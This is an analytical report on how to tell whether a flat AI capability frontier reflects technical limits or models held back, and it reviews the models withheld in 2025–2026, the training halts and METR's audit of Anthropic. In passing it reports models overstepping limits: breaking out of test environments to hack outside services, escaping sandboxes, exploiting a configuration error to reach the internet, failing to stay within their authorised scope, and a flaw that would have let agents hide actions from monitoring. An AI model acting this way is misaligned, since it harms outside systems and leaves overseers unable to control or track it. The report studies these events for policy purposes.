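Pretraining loss tests for only one kind of limit. A warning sign would be a large training run whose loss came out clearly higher than the developer had predicted from smaller runs. A slowing decline is expected, because each further increase in computing power normally reduces the loss by less. If the loss stayed on trend, a failure of pretraining would be unlikely, but post-training could still have stalled, or lower loss might no longer be producing more useful models. Developers measure loss on different texts, so outsiders can't directly compare one company's figure with another's.

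Training dates show whether a lab had a better model than the one it had released. Buck writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its release. Post-training took up part of that time, so the finished model went unreleased for less than seven months. Buck also estimates that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, because a forerunner called Q* existed by November 2023.

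The flattest stretch of the ECI record ran from March 2023 to April 2024, and the Q* date falls within it. For roughly the last five months of that stretch, OpenAI apparently had an early form of the method that later produced a much larger gain. But Q* may have been a research prototype. To show that OpenAI was withholding a better model, someone would need to know when it had a trained model that beat GPT-4.

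Separating withheld models from technical limits requires test results as well as training dates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. The dates show that training continued over the summer, but only test results can show whether the models were better than those on sale. Keeping a model in-house doesn't show that it is good. When Anthropic reportedly withheld Claude 3.5 Opus in late 2024, some people took this as a sign that the model was not much better than the smaller one customers already had.

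### Evidence from the market

If internal progress continued at 15 ECI points a year while releases stopped for nine months, developers would accumulate about 11 points of unreleased improvement. Releasing it all at once would produce a jump about four times as large as those GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made after the pauses of 2025. But a company might release the improvement in stages, so a small first jump would be only weak evidence against withholding.

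Companies that use similar methods and much the same public text should hit a technical limit at about the same level. If they are withholding stronger models instead, their public models should stall at different levels, depending on what each company last released. A legal threshold could hide this difference. If a government required special permission for any model above a certain score on a hacking test, every company might stop just below that score, which would look much like a technical limit.

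If a follower surpasses the leading developers' best public model, that level can't have been a hard technical limit, although the leaders may have stopped training rather than withheld a better model. If a follower stalls at that level, the cause is less clear, because it may have reached the same limit, run short of chips, or depended on distilling models that the leaders no longer release.

This evidence also takes months to appear. Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by about four months, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023 (range 4 to 14). A three-month plateau would probably end before followers reached the same level and could test whether it was a technical limit.

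*How far behind are open models* uses a method that could show when an open model overtakes the closed ones. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. If the leading closed models stalled for long enough, an open model would cross the next threshold first, and the gap would become negative. Even then, the open model might be worse at practical work. According to the analysis, the gap on real tasks is probably larger than even private tests indicate, because large closed developers have more varied data, get more feedback from business customers, and focus less on benchmark scores.

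Observers can compare countries whose restrictions differ. If a company launches a model in only some of them, the access restriction is immediately obvious, but observers can't detect a model this way if the company sells it nowhere. To test whether US developers were all withholding their best models, they would need equally capable developers in a country with lighter restrictions. Epoch AI reports that US developers have built every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023, so no such country exists yet.

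### Evidence that fits both explanations

Continued spending doesn't prove that companies are seeing progress internally, because a company that had hit a limit would also spend heavily to get past it, and it would still need chips to serve its existing customers. How a company divides its computing power would be more informative than the total. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that developers report how much of their internal use goes to internal models and how much to public ones. A large shift towards models that customers can't use would fit withholding much better than a technical limit.

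Warnings from insiders deserve more attention than spending, but they have a similar weakness. thezvi argues that employees were loudly saying progress was fast well before METR's assessment of Anthropic supported them. They may well have been right, but people who fear what AI will become in a few years would keep warning about it during a stall, so their warnings are weak evidence against one.

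Insiders can also be wrong. Buck recalls that ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who worked on it, and that DeepSeek V3 was better than most employees of US companies expected. Employees mostly know about their own company and rely on rumours about the others. An insider's warning would be much stronger evidence if it included a specific ability and date that outsiders could check later.

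Frequent small releases are just as ambiguous. Customers would see them if progress had become difficult, but also if a company sold only distilled versions of its best model, as one participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* predicted.

Similar scores among leading models don't necessarily mean that they have reached a lasting technical limit. When DeepSeek roughly matched GPT-4 on a much smaller reported budget, some observers suspected that pretraining had a natural ceiling at that level, because two such different efforts had produced similar results. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, and the match had other possible explanations. A developer attracts attention when it catches up with the leader, so observers would tend to notice DeepSeek at just that point. DeepSeek could also have trained on GPT-4's outputs and inherited something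 close to GPT-4's level.

### A worked example with illustrative numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a prior opinion with new evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under withholding ÷ probability of the evidence under a technical limit)

All the probabilities below are illustrative. Suppose that the public frontier has been flat for nine months and that withholding and a technical limit seem equally likely, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A developer then releases a model with a very large jump in capability. Someone judges that a jump this large had a 50% chance under withholding and a 10% chance under a technical limit, where it would have to come from luck or a quirk of the tests:

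1 × (0.50 ÷ 0.10) = 5

The odds are now 5 to 1 for withholding, or a probability of about 83%. But someone who began at 1 to 3, thinking a technical limit was three times as likely, would end at 5 to 3.

The 10% figure leaves out the possibility that researchers found a new method and broke through the limit. Suppose that a breakthrough during the nine months had a 50% chance under the technical explanation, and that it would produce a jump this large half the time. Without a breakthrough, the chance of the jump is still 10%. The probability of the jump under a technical limit becomes:

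0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30

Even prior odds now give posterior odds of only 5 to 3 (0.50 ÷ 0.30), or a probability of about 63%. The jump is much weaker evidence than before, although nothing about the released model has changed.

OpenAI's first reasoning models brought a large gain in autumn 2024 through a new method that the company had kept secret for months. Anyone who saw only the jump could have attributed it to a breakthrough or to withholding, and either explanation would have been partly right.

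Now suppose the developer reveals when the new model finished training. Given the jump, a wait of six months or more before release might have an 80% chance under withholding and a 4% chance under a technical limit. Such a wait would multiply the odds of withholding by 20, from 5:3 to about 33:1. A shorter wait would have chances of 20% and 96%, which would lower the odds from 5:3 to about 1:3.

A short wait is less conclusive because the company may have withheld several earlier models and then released only the newest. The training date and test score of every strong model it finished in those nine months would settle the question without a probability estimate. If one of them clearly beat the public record and stayed unreleased, the company was withholding a better model.

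Such a list could also show that both causes contributed. If the first better model finished training at the end of the third month of a nine-month plateau, the company had no better model until then but had one for the remaining six months. Allowing two of those six months for ordinary testing and preparation, access restrictions would account for about four months of the plateau.

The formula also shows why weak evidence is a poor substitute for a date. Suppose that spending, warnings, small releases and similar scores are each 1.2 times as likely under withholding as under technical limits. Multiplying the four ratios gives only about 2 to 1, and even that is too high because it assumes the four are independent. A company that is optimistic about its research will probably both spend more and talk more about what is coming.

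### The problem of unfalsifiability

The claim that a company is withholding a better model can explain any flat record. People who believe it can say that a company that releases no new model is hiding one, and that a company that releases a weak model is selling a reduced version and keeping the good one. If the company denies having anything better, they can say it would deny it anyway.

Someone who reasons like this can't also treat a large jump as strong confirmation. If a jump has a 50% chance under withholding, so does the absence of a jump. Under the technical explanation in its simplest form, those chances were 10% and 90%. Starting from even odds, a jump therefore moves the odds to 5 to 1 for withholding, and a release without a jump moves them to 5 to 9, slightly against it.

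The technical explanation has a similar problem. Around the beginning of 2025, some people still argued that progress had stalled apart from reasoning models, even though most of the new progress was in reasoning models. Anyone who excludes each method that works can keep finding a plateau among the rest.

Both claims become testable once they include a date and a size, for example "On 1 March, at least one leading developer had a finished model that scored at least five ECI points above the best public one." Five points is a sensible minimum because the margin of error on a leading model's score can be about three points in either direction.

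The claim that companies are withholding stronger models would be much weaker if audited internal scores stayed as flat as the public ones, if training records showed no stronger model, or if the end of a restriction brought only an ordinary improvement. Someone could still argue that the company had hidden a model from the auditor, but that adds an assumption that may itself be false.

To rule out withholding, an auditor would have to account for every model a company has, although finding one unreleased model better than the public ones would be enough to prove it. Companies may not allow that much access. Even in METR's unusually open investigation, Anthropic withheld some information that it considered too sensitive, according to thezvi. Records of computing power could provide a check, because a company whose known training runs, experiments and customer services used nearly all its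 chips would have little capacity left for a large secret run. The records would also help distinguish a technical limit from a halt in training, since a company that had halted would no longer be using its chips to train stronger models.

### Who could supply the evidence?

| Observation | Who could supply it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test scores | Developers, with an outside auditor to check them | The same test, harness and computing budget for internal and public models, with questions that developers haven't seen |
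| Pretraining loss | Developers | Results from several runs on the same text, with the computing power for each |
| Training dates | Developers, auditors, and governments that test models before release | A complete list of finished models, including those that developers never released |
| Size of the jump | Anyone who can use the new model | One fixed version of a test that is still hard for old and new models |
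| Leading rivals | Independent testers | Common tests, and a record of the rules that applied to each company |
| Followers | Anyone who can run open-weight models | Private tests, and information about distillation |
| Countries with different restrictions | Customers and researchers in each country | Launch dates and a list of disabled abilities for each market |

Outsiders can already collect much of the market evidence, but they depend on developers for the internal evidence, and current rules don't require developers to provide enough of it. California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for information on how developers use their models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that neither specifies what information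 about internal deployments developers should disclose. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* adds that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is unclear, so an internal system in daily use could fall outside the rules entirely.

The disclosure proposal would have developers report benchmark scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. That would produce at least three sets of scores during a nine-month plateau, which is probably enough to see whether internal models were advancing. However, the strongest models may be close to saturating its two suggested benchmarks, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. The proposal also leaves out any strong model that a company has finished but left idle, so testing for withheld models would require a broader reporting rule.

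Staff surveys can't replace these scores. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's employee survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. There were problems with the sample and with the framing and coarseness of the questions, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

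Public summaries may lose important detail as well. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that outsiders learned of this difference because an evaluator had seen both versions.

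Giving an auditor access doesn't give the public the same access. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup could show other companies how to go faster. Congress could subpoena the full version, as thezvi recommends.

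Settling a dispute about a plateau should require less sensitive information. A test score and the month training ended reveal little about how a company built a model, and Anthropic has already allowed METR to publish such months for three unreleased models. Competitors could still benefit from early news of a new model. The disclosure proposal therefore suggests that developers first tell auditors and regulators how their internal models relate to their public ones, then tell everyone else after a short delay. They could disclose scores and training dates the same way. The public would learn about a withheld model somewhat late, but an auditor could confirm during the plateau whether one existed.

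## What was held back in 2025 and 2026, and who decided?

Companies announced most of the strong models they are known to have held back in 2025 and 2026, which is how outsiders learned of them. Companies could have finished other models without mentioning them, so the cases below are a minimum.

The full lag from the end of training to release is unknown for nearly all of these models because their training dates are unavailable. The table instead gives the visible delay, from the first public sign of a restriction to the day ordinary paying customers could use the model. If training had ended by that first sign, the full lag is at least as long as the visible delay. GPT-6 Astra was still in development when OpenAI announced its delay, so its full lag may be shorter.

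| Model | Restriction began | Who decided | Stated reason | Visible delay | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | July 2025 | OpenAI | Unclear | Months | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Anthropic | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | No general release | Mythos 5 followed in June, also for selected users |
| GPT-Rosalind | By May 2026 | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Selected users only as of May, unclear since |
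| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Anthropic, joined by the US government from 12 to 30 June | Abilities in cybersecurity and other risky fields, then national security | No general release | Some US partners regained access from 26 June |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June 2026 | US government for foreign nationals, Anthropic for everyone else | National security, without details | 19 days | Back on sale from 1 July |
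| GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | OpenAI, at the US government's request | Government checks for security threats | At most about ten weeks | OpenAI's leading public model by 1 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Possibly critical hacking abilities | 28 days | On sale from 4 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelved | GPT-6.2 Astra launched on 17 November |
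| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | Google | Further testing | 13 days | On sale from 13 October |

Developers acted alone in six of these nine cases. The US government played a part in the other three, all in June 2026.

### Models that developers chose to hold back

The olympiad model is the oldest and vaguest case. In AI Frontiers, Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney described it as one example of a common pattern, in which companies keep for internal use systems considerably ahead of anything on sale. They expected these internal models to be the first with dangerous abilities such as hacking and bioweapon design, and wanted more outside oversight of them and better protection against theft.

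Their expectation about hacking fits the events of 2026 well. The olympiad model is weaker evidence of deliberate withholding, because a research model that wins a medal may still need a lot of work before it is a useful product. Customers also got better models in the meantime, with the best public ECI score rising five points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December.

Claude Mythos Preview is a much clearer case. AI Central writes that its speed at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities alarmed national security officials. Its developer restricted the model first, and the White House reacted by considering mandatory evaluations before release.

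OpenAI also offered some models only to selected users that spring. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT-Rosalind beside Mythos as trusted-access releases. GPT-5.5 itself had been on general sale since 23 April, so restricting GPT-5.5 Cyber held back less than it might appear to.

Google limited Gemini 4 Argon to selected testers for about two weeks, which is hard to tell apart from an ordinary staged launch. When the company announced the model on 30 September, only vetted cybersecurity partners and a few other testers could use it, and Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* noted that there was no date for a public release. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google headlined this as availability "for everyone", but Digital Trends' *Gemini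 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reported that free users still had to wait.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra left the best public record of how a developer reaches such a decision. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy dating from December 2023. Either of two abilities is enough for that rating:

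- The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help.
- The model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI therefore appears to have made the decision itself, though not entirely freely, because its own framework required stronger safeguards before the work could continue.

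Further tests supported the stated reason. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during a benchmark meant to test it on known ones. In another test, it broke out of a browser's protected environment and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and judged its new safeguards good enough for release. Two days later, it began giving Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying users to follow (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). Business and Pro customers began receiving it on 4 September (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*).

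In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The next Astra on sale was GPT-6.2, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as that model's predecessor. OpenAI did produce a 6.1 version of Sol, its cheaper line. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a better Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have launched.

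This case involves both an access restriction and a technical limit. OpenAI decided not to sell a model it had built because it could not yet control the model's behavior well enough. If that problem gets harder as models become more capable, publicly available models could stop improving for a technical reason even while internal models' scores keep rising.

### What the US government did in June 2026

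Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the same week. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only partners in Project Glasswing got Mythos 5 (The Tech Outlook, *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). At 5:21pm Eastern Time on 12 June, the company received a government directive under export-control powers, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) that the directive came from the Commerce Department.

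The directive barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that it did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not tell which users were foreign. Responsibility for the shutdown is therefore divided, since the government made it illegal to serve some customers and Anthropic cut off the rest in order to comply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the order, tells companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A company with such controls could keep selling to Americans under a similar order.

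According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a bypass method, presumably for the safeguards.

Anthropic and the administration were also in a legal fight at the time. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive. This dispute may have influenced the export order, but a wider policy on powerful models is at least as plausible an explanation, because the government asked OpenAI to restrict a model in the same month.

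On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, but not Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first despite its more dangerous abilities, probably because the government could approve its few users one by one. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

For those 19 days, the best model an ordinary customer could use was probably GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 0.8 ECI points below Fable 5, a gap smaller than the margin of error. ECI is a general index, so a customer who relied on Fable 5 for something it did particularly well may have lost much more.

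OpenAI's restriction was less strict. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the idea of extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". By 1 September, Fortune (2026) described GPT-5.6 Sol as the company's current frontier model, so the staggered launch lasted at most about ten weeks and probably less.

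Launching GPT-5.6 Sol earlier would hardly have changed the highest ECI score among publicly available models. The model scored slightly below Fable 5, so it could have raised the maximum only while Fable 5 was off sale, and then by no more than 0.8 points.

### Withholding a model or disabling its abilities

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a base model, so counting Mythos 5 as a whole generation that Anthropic kept from the public would be misleading. For most purposes, Fable customers had the new model in the week it launched. They lost capability only in the few fields where Anthropic had reduced what Fable could do. Under the earlier formula, this is a loss from safeguards with no extra release lag.

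By contrast, ordinary customers could not use Mythos Preview even for harmless work, and they had no other Mythos model from April until Fable 5 arrived in June. If Mythos Preview was ahead of the market in writing or mathematics, they missed those gains as well as the hacking abilities.

OpenAI released Astra to paying customers but limited its advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. A programme called Daybreak Blue was to extend those abilities to more people who defend computer systems. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed cyber requests that used tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

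Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, but OpenAI explained that the cyber results reflected Daybreak Blue access, not the default version. Using that score as the public frontier in hacking therefore overstates what ordinary customers can do. The usual worry about hidden models is that public scores are too low.

Safeguards can also disrupt unrelated work. OpenAI warned that its monitors might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some that don't appear related to cybersecurity and some long-running agent tasks. That could hurt performance on the long, unsupervised tasks by which people now judge frontier models.

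Benchmarks may not reflect this drawback. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 left out nine tasks on which Fable had switched to a substitute model. Safeguards are a likely reason for the switches. Leaving out these tasks makes sense for comparing the two models, but a customer with one of them would have received the substitute's answer.

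### How long did Europe have to wait?

The previously mentioned study of 375 releases by four developers comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and covers June 2018 to May 2026. GovAI's researchers compared each launch in the EU and the UK with the US launch, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay. Their report has not been formally peer reviewed.

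Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Together these percentages come to about 67 cases, close to the researchers' count of 68, so a model affected in both markets apparently counts twice. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

Customers in Britain and the EU almost always got the model that led the ECI as soon as US customers did. British customers never had to wait. EU customers waited once, when Claude 3 Opus reached Anthropic's web app 71 days after the US launch, though EU developers could use it through the API from the first day.

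The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. They attribute nine to other causes, including shortages of computing power and missing language support. Data protection law appears to have been the main obstacle, especially its rules on training on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or video faced more difficulty than text models. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, so the researchers attribute the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply.

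John Lidiard, a co-author, stated the conclusion more firmly to Euronews (2026), saying that European regulation, "primarily the GDPR" (the EU's data protection law), had led companies to delay or withhold models. The data support the direction of his claim, but companies have a reason to blame regulators in public when a product isn't ready, and a study based on public sources can't fully correct for that. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays. Its rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and regulators could not yet enforce them.

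Delays became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies withheld a publicly released model from either market. In June, Europeans lost access to Fable 5 because of an American order, and the researchers suggest that US national security concerns may now limit Europeans' access more than European regulation does.

### Halts in training

A halt in training holds up a company's next model, unlike a delayed release. OpenAI both halted training and delayed a release in the summer of 2026, and reports of its "pause" often didn't distinguish between the two.

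The first halt came after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on its research clusters in ways that let them execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

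Much of OpenAI's research continued while its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes smaller training runs and evaluations that were still going ahead. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, after setting new safety requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

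In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It did not halt all training, and it finished training several unreleased models between July and October.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it must have begun around 20 September. It covered internal use of the frontier models as well as reinforcement learning. While it lasted, OpenAI's researchers apparently lost much of their usual advantage over customers.

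Before restarting training, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified OpenAI's fixes, so outsiders could not fully confirm that the causes of the halt were gone.

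### Could the halts have slowed the internal frontier?

OpenAI wrote that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A rough calculation suggests the delays were small compared with a year's progress.

The two halts lasted 25 days in total. If OpenAI's internal models had been improving by 15 ECI points a year and had stopped improving completely for that time, the company would have lost about one point. The large reinforcement learning run was on hold for longer. An incident in July means that hold began no earlier than 1 July, so it lasted at most 58 days. Adding the 11 days in September gives 69 days, or just under three points at the same rate. The loss was probably smaller because other work continued, but it could have been larger if engineers spent months moving projects to the new environments, as OpenAI's description of unfinished migrations in August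 suggests.

OpenAI's next launch, GPT-6.2 Astra, came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so the halts don't appear to have seriously delayed the lab. Some of the work behind the model may predate the halts, though, so their full effect might only appear in models from 2027.

The new safeguards may matter more than the lost weeks, because they are permanent. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power a monitored model uses when it runs. With the same chips, the company can run about a sixth less of that work. The world's AI computing capacity has grown so quickly since 2022 that about two months of average growth, at most, would make up for this. Like a constant release lag, the overhead shifts the capability curve back once without flattening it.

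The export order could also have slowed research at Anthropic, since it barred the company's foreign employees from using its two best models. No other government restriction that year is known to have limited a developer's internal use of its own models. The ban probably lasted less than three weeks for most of the foreign employees, which is too short to explain much of an apparent plateau.

None of these episodes stopped every leading developer, so one company's internal frontier could keep rising while another waited. Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seemed to expect this when he spoke of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI" in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

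Amodei tried to address this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that led to the antitrust suit. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators alone don't slow training, but they could supply the audited scores and training dates that outsiders lack. Coordinating the pace would slow the internal frontier if companies kept to the agreement, but no company can do this alone, and competition law makes it risky to try.

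### What happened to the public frontier in the meantime?

The companies mostly held models back at different times, so customers could turn to a competitor. While Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which set a new ECI record. The main exception was June, when the US government kept Fable 5 off the market and limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners during the same weeks. The companies would have struggled to arrange this legally among themselves.

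Autumn is a better test, because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and halted training while Google was still limiting access to Argon. Mynavi News reports several scores on the same version of the Artificial Analysis index (5.0.1), so they can be compared. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, about the same as GPT-6 Astra, while Fable 5.2 led with 65. GPT-6 Astra had tied for first place when it launched in September, so the best public score rose by roughly eight points in about ten weeks.

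The cost of a task on that index also fell, from $6.24 with GPT-6 Astra to $1.01 with GPT-6.2 Sol, though the two models scored nearly the same. If the autumn restrictions caused a plateau, it must have been very short or limited to particular abilities such as hacking.

The delay of Astra in August is the best candidate for a restriction that held down the public record. Fable 5 set the ECI record on 9 June, and Astra arrived 86 days later with an estimated score about five points higher. If no other model beat the record in between, it was flat for those 86 days, and OpenAI's announced delay accounts for 28 of them. The two-week training halt also affected some work on Astra. If the halt ended before 7 August, it and the delay together account for at most 42 days, about half of the flat period. Both figures are probably too high, because OpenAI was still developing Astra on 7 August and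 would have needed some of that time anyway.

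## What do internal measurements show about unreleased models?

Launch dates and public scores can't show how much models improved inside the companies before release. METR's investigation of Anthropic comes closest to an outside measurement. It ran from 12 August 2026, five days after OpenAI announced the delay of Astra, to 29 October. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. If that is even roughly right, Anthropic had not hit a technical limit on the kinds of tasks METR could measure. Unreleased models may not explain why this rate differs from the steadier public trend, because Anthropic also measures progress in its own way.

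### What METR could see

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them. METR therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it evaluates.

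Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for internal models, figures on training compute, and data on efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning. thezvi, who reproduces METR's summary of the data, also lists headcounts, employee surveys, spending on AI agents, and a forecast of a future model's performance. METR interviewed about 15 key employees, though not on particularly sensitive topics.

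Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR's estimate therefore seems to depend largely on scores that Anthropic's own staff produced. If the staff tested new models more generously than old ones, METR would have had trouble noticing.

The Indian Express reports that the three recent unreleased models are code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. When METR published its assessment, Model 2 had therefore gone unreleased for at least 97 days and Model 3 for at least 36. Model 4 may have finished training only a few days earlier.

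Those waits are weak evidence of deliberate withholding. Claude Fable 5.2 was leading a public ranking by mid-November, so one of the three unreleased models could have been Fable 5.2 awaiting an ordinary launch. Model 2 had waited longer than the two months that the America First Policy Institute estimated for early 2026, but Anthropic may have skipped it because a better model was nearly ready. METR also identified a model from 2022, long before the disputes of 2026, that Anthropic never released.

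### How METR measured the acceleration

Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI, using the same statistical method but different data. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the data cover about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, combined with Epoch AI's public results. Few scores link the internal tests to the public ones, so a point on Anthropic's index isn't directly comparable with a point on the public index.

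Anthropic can add harder internal tests as its models improve, so the scores are less likely to level off for lack of difficult questions. But a company will probably write most of its tests for abilities it is trying to improve, so its models may advance faster on those tests than on anyone else's.

To look for an acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores, one on each side of a chosen date. In the simplest version the lines meet at that date:

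score before the break = a + b × t

score after the break = a + b × t₀ + k × b × (t − t₀)

Here t is time in years, t₀ is the date of the break, a is the starting score, and b is the yearly gain before the break. The rate after the break divided by the rate before it is k, which equals 1 if the rate did not change. With the break in October 2025, METR estimated k at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

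Anthropic had earlier measured a gain of about 13.6 AECI points a year for its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6. If b is close to that rate, a ratio of 1.9 means about 26 points a year. METR expressed the same result in calendar time, saying that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years from October 2023 to October 2025 (quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

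The estimate is fragile, though. Anthropic's figure of 13.6 came from only eight models, and one unusually strong model can noticeably tilt a line fitted to so few points. Lorica reports that METR's ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. At 1.1, a year would bring only about 13 months of progress at the old rate, which is almost no acceleration. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 therefore understates the uncertainty, because it assumes a single method. The wider range is not itself a confidence interval, and its extremes may come from poor choices of method.

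| Estimate | Models or judgement behind it | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic's models, without the newest unreleased ones | 1.7 times |
| METR's main calculation | Anthropic's models, with newer unreleased ones | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | Different ways of treating the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
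| METR's calculation across developers | Anthropic's models and other developers' | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | All the evidence it saw | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

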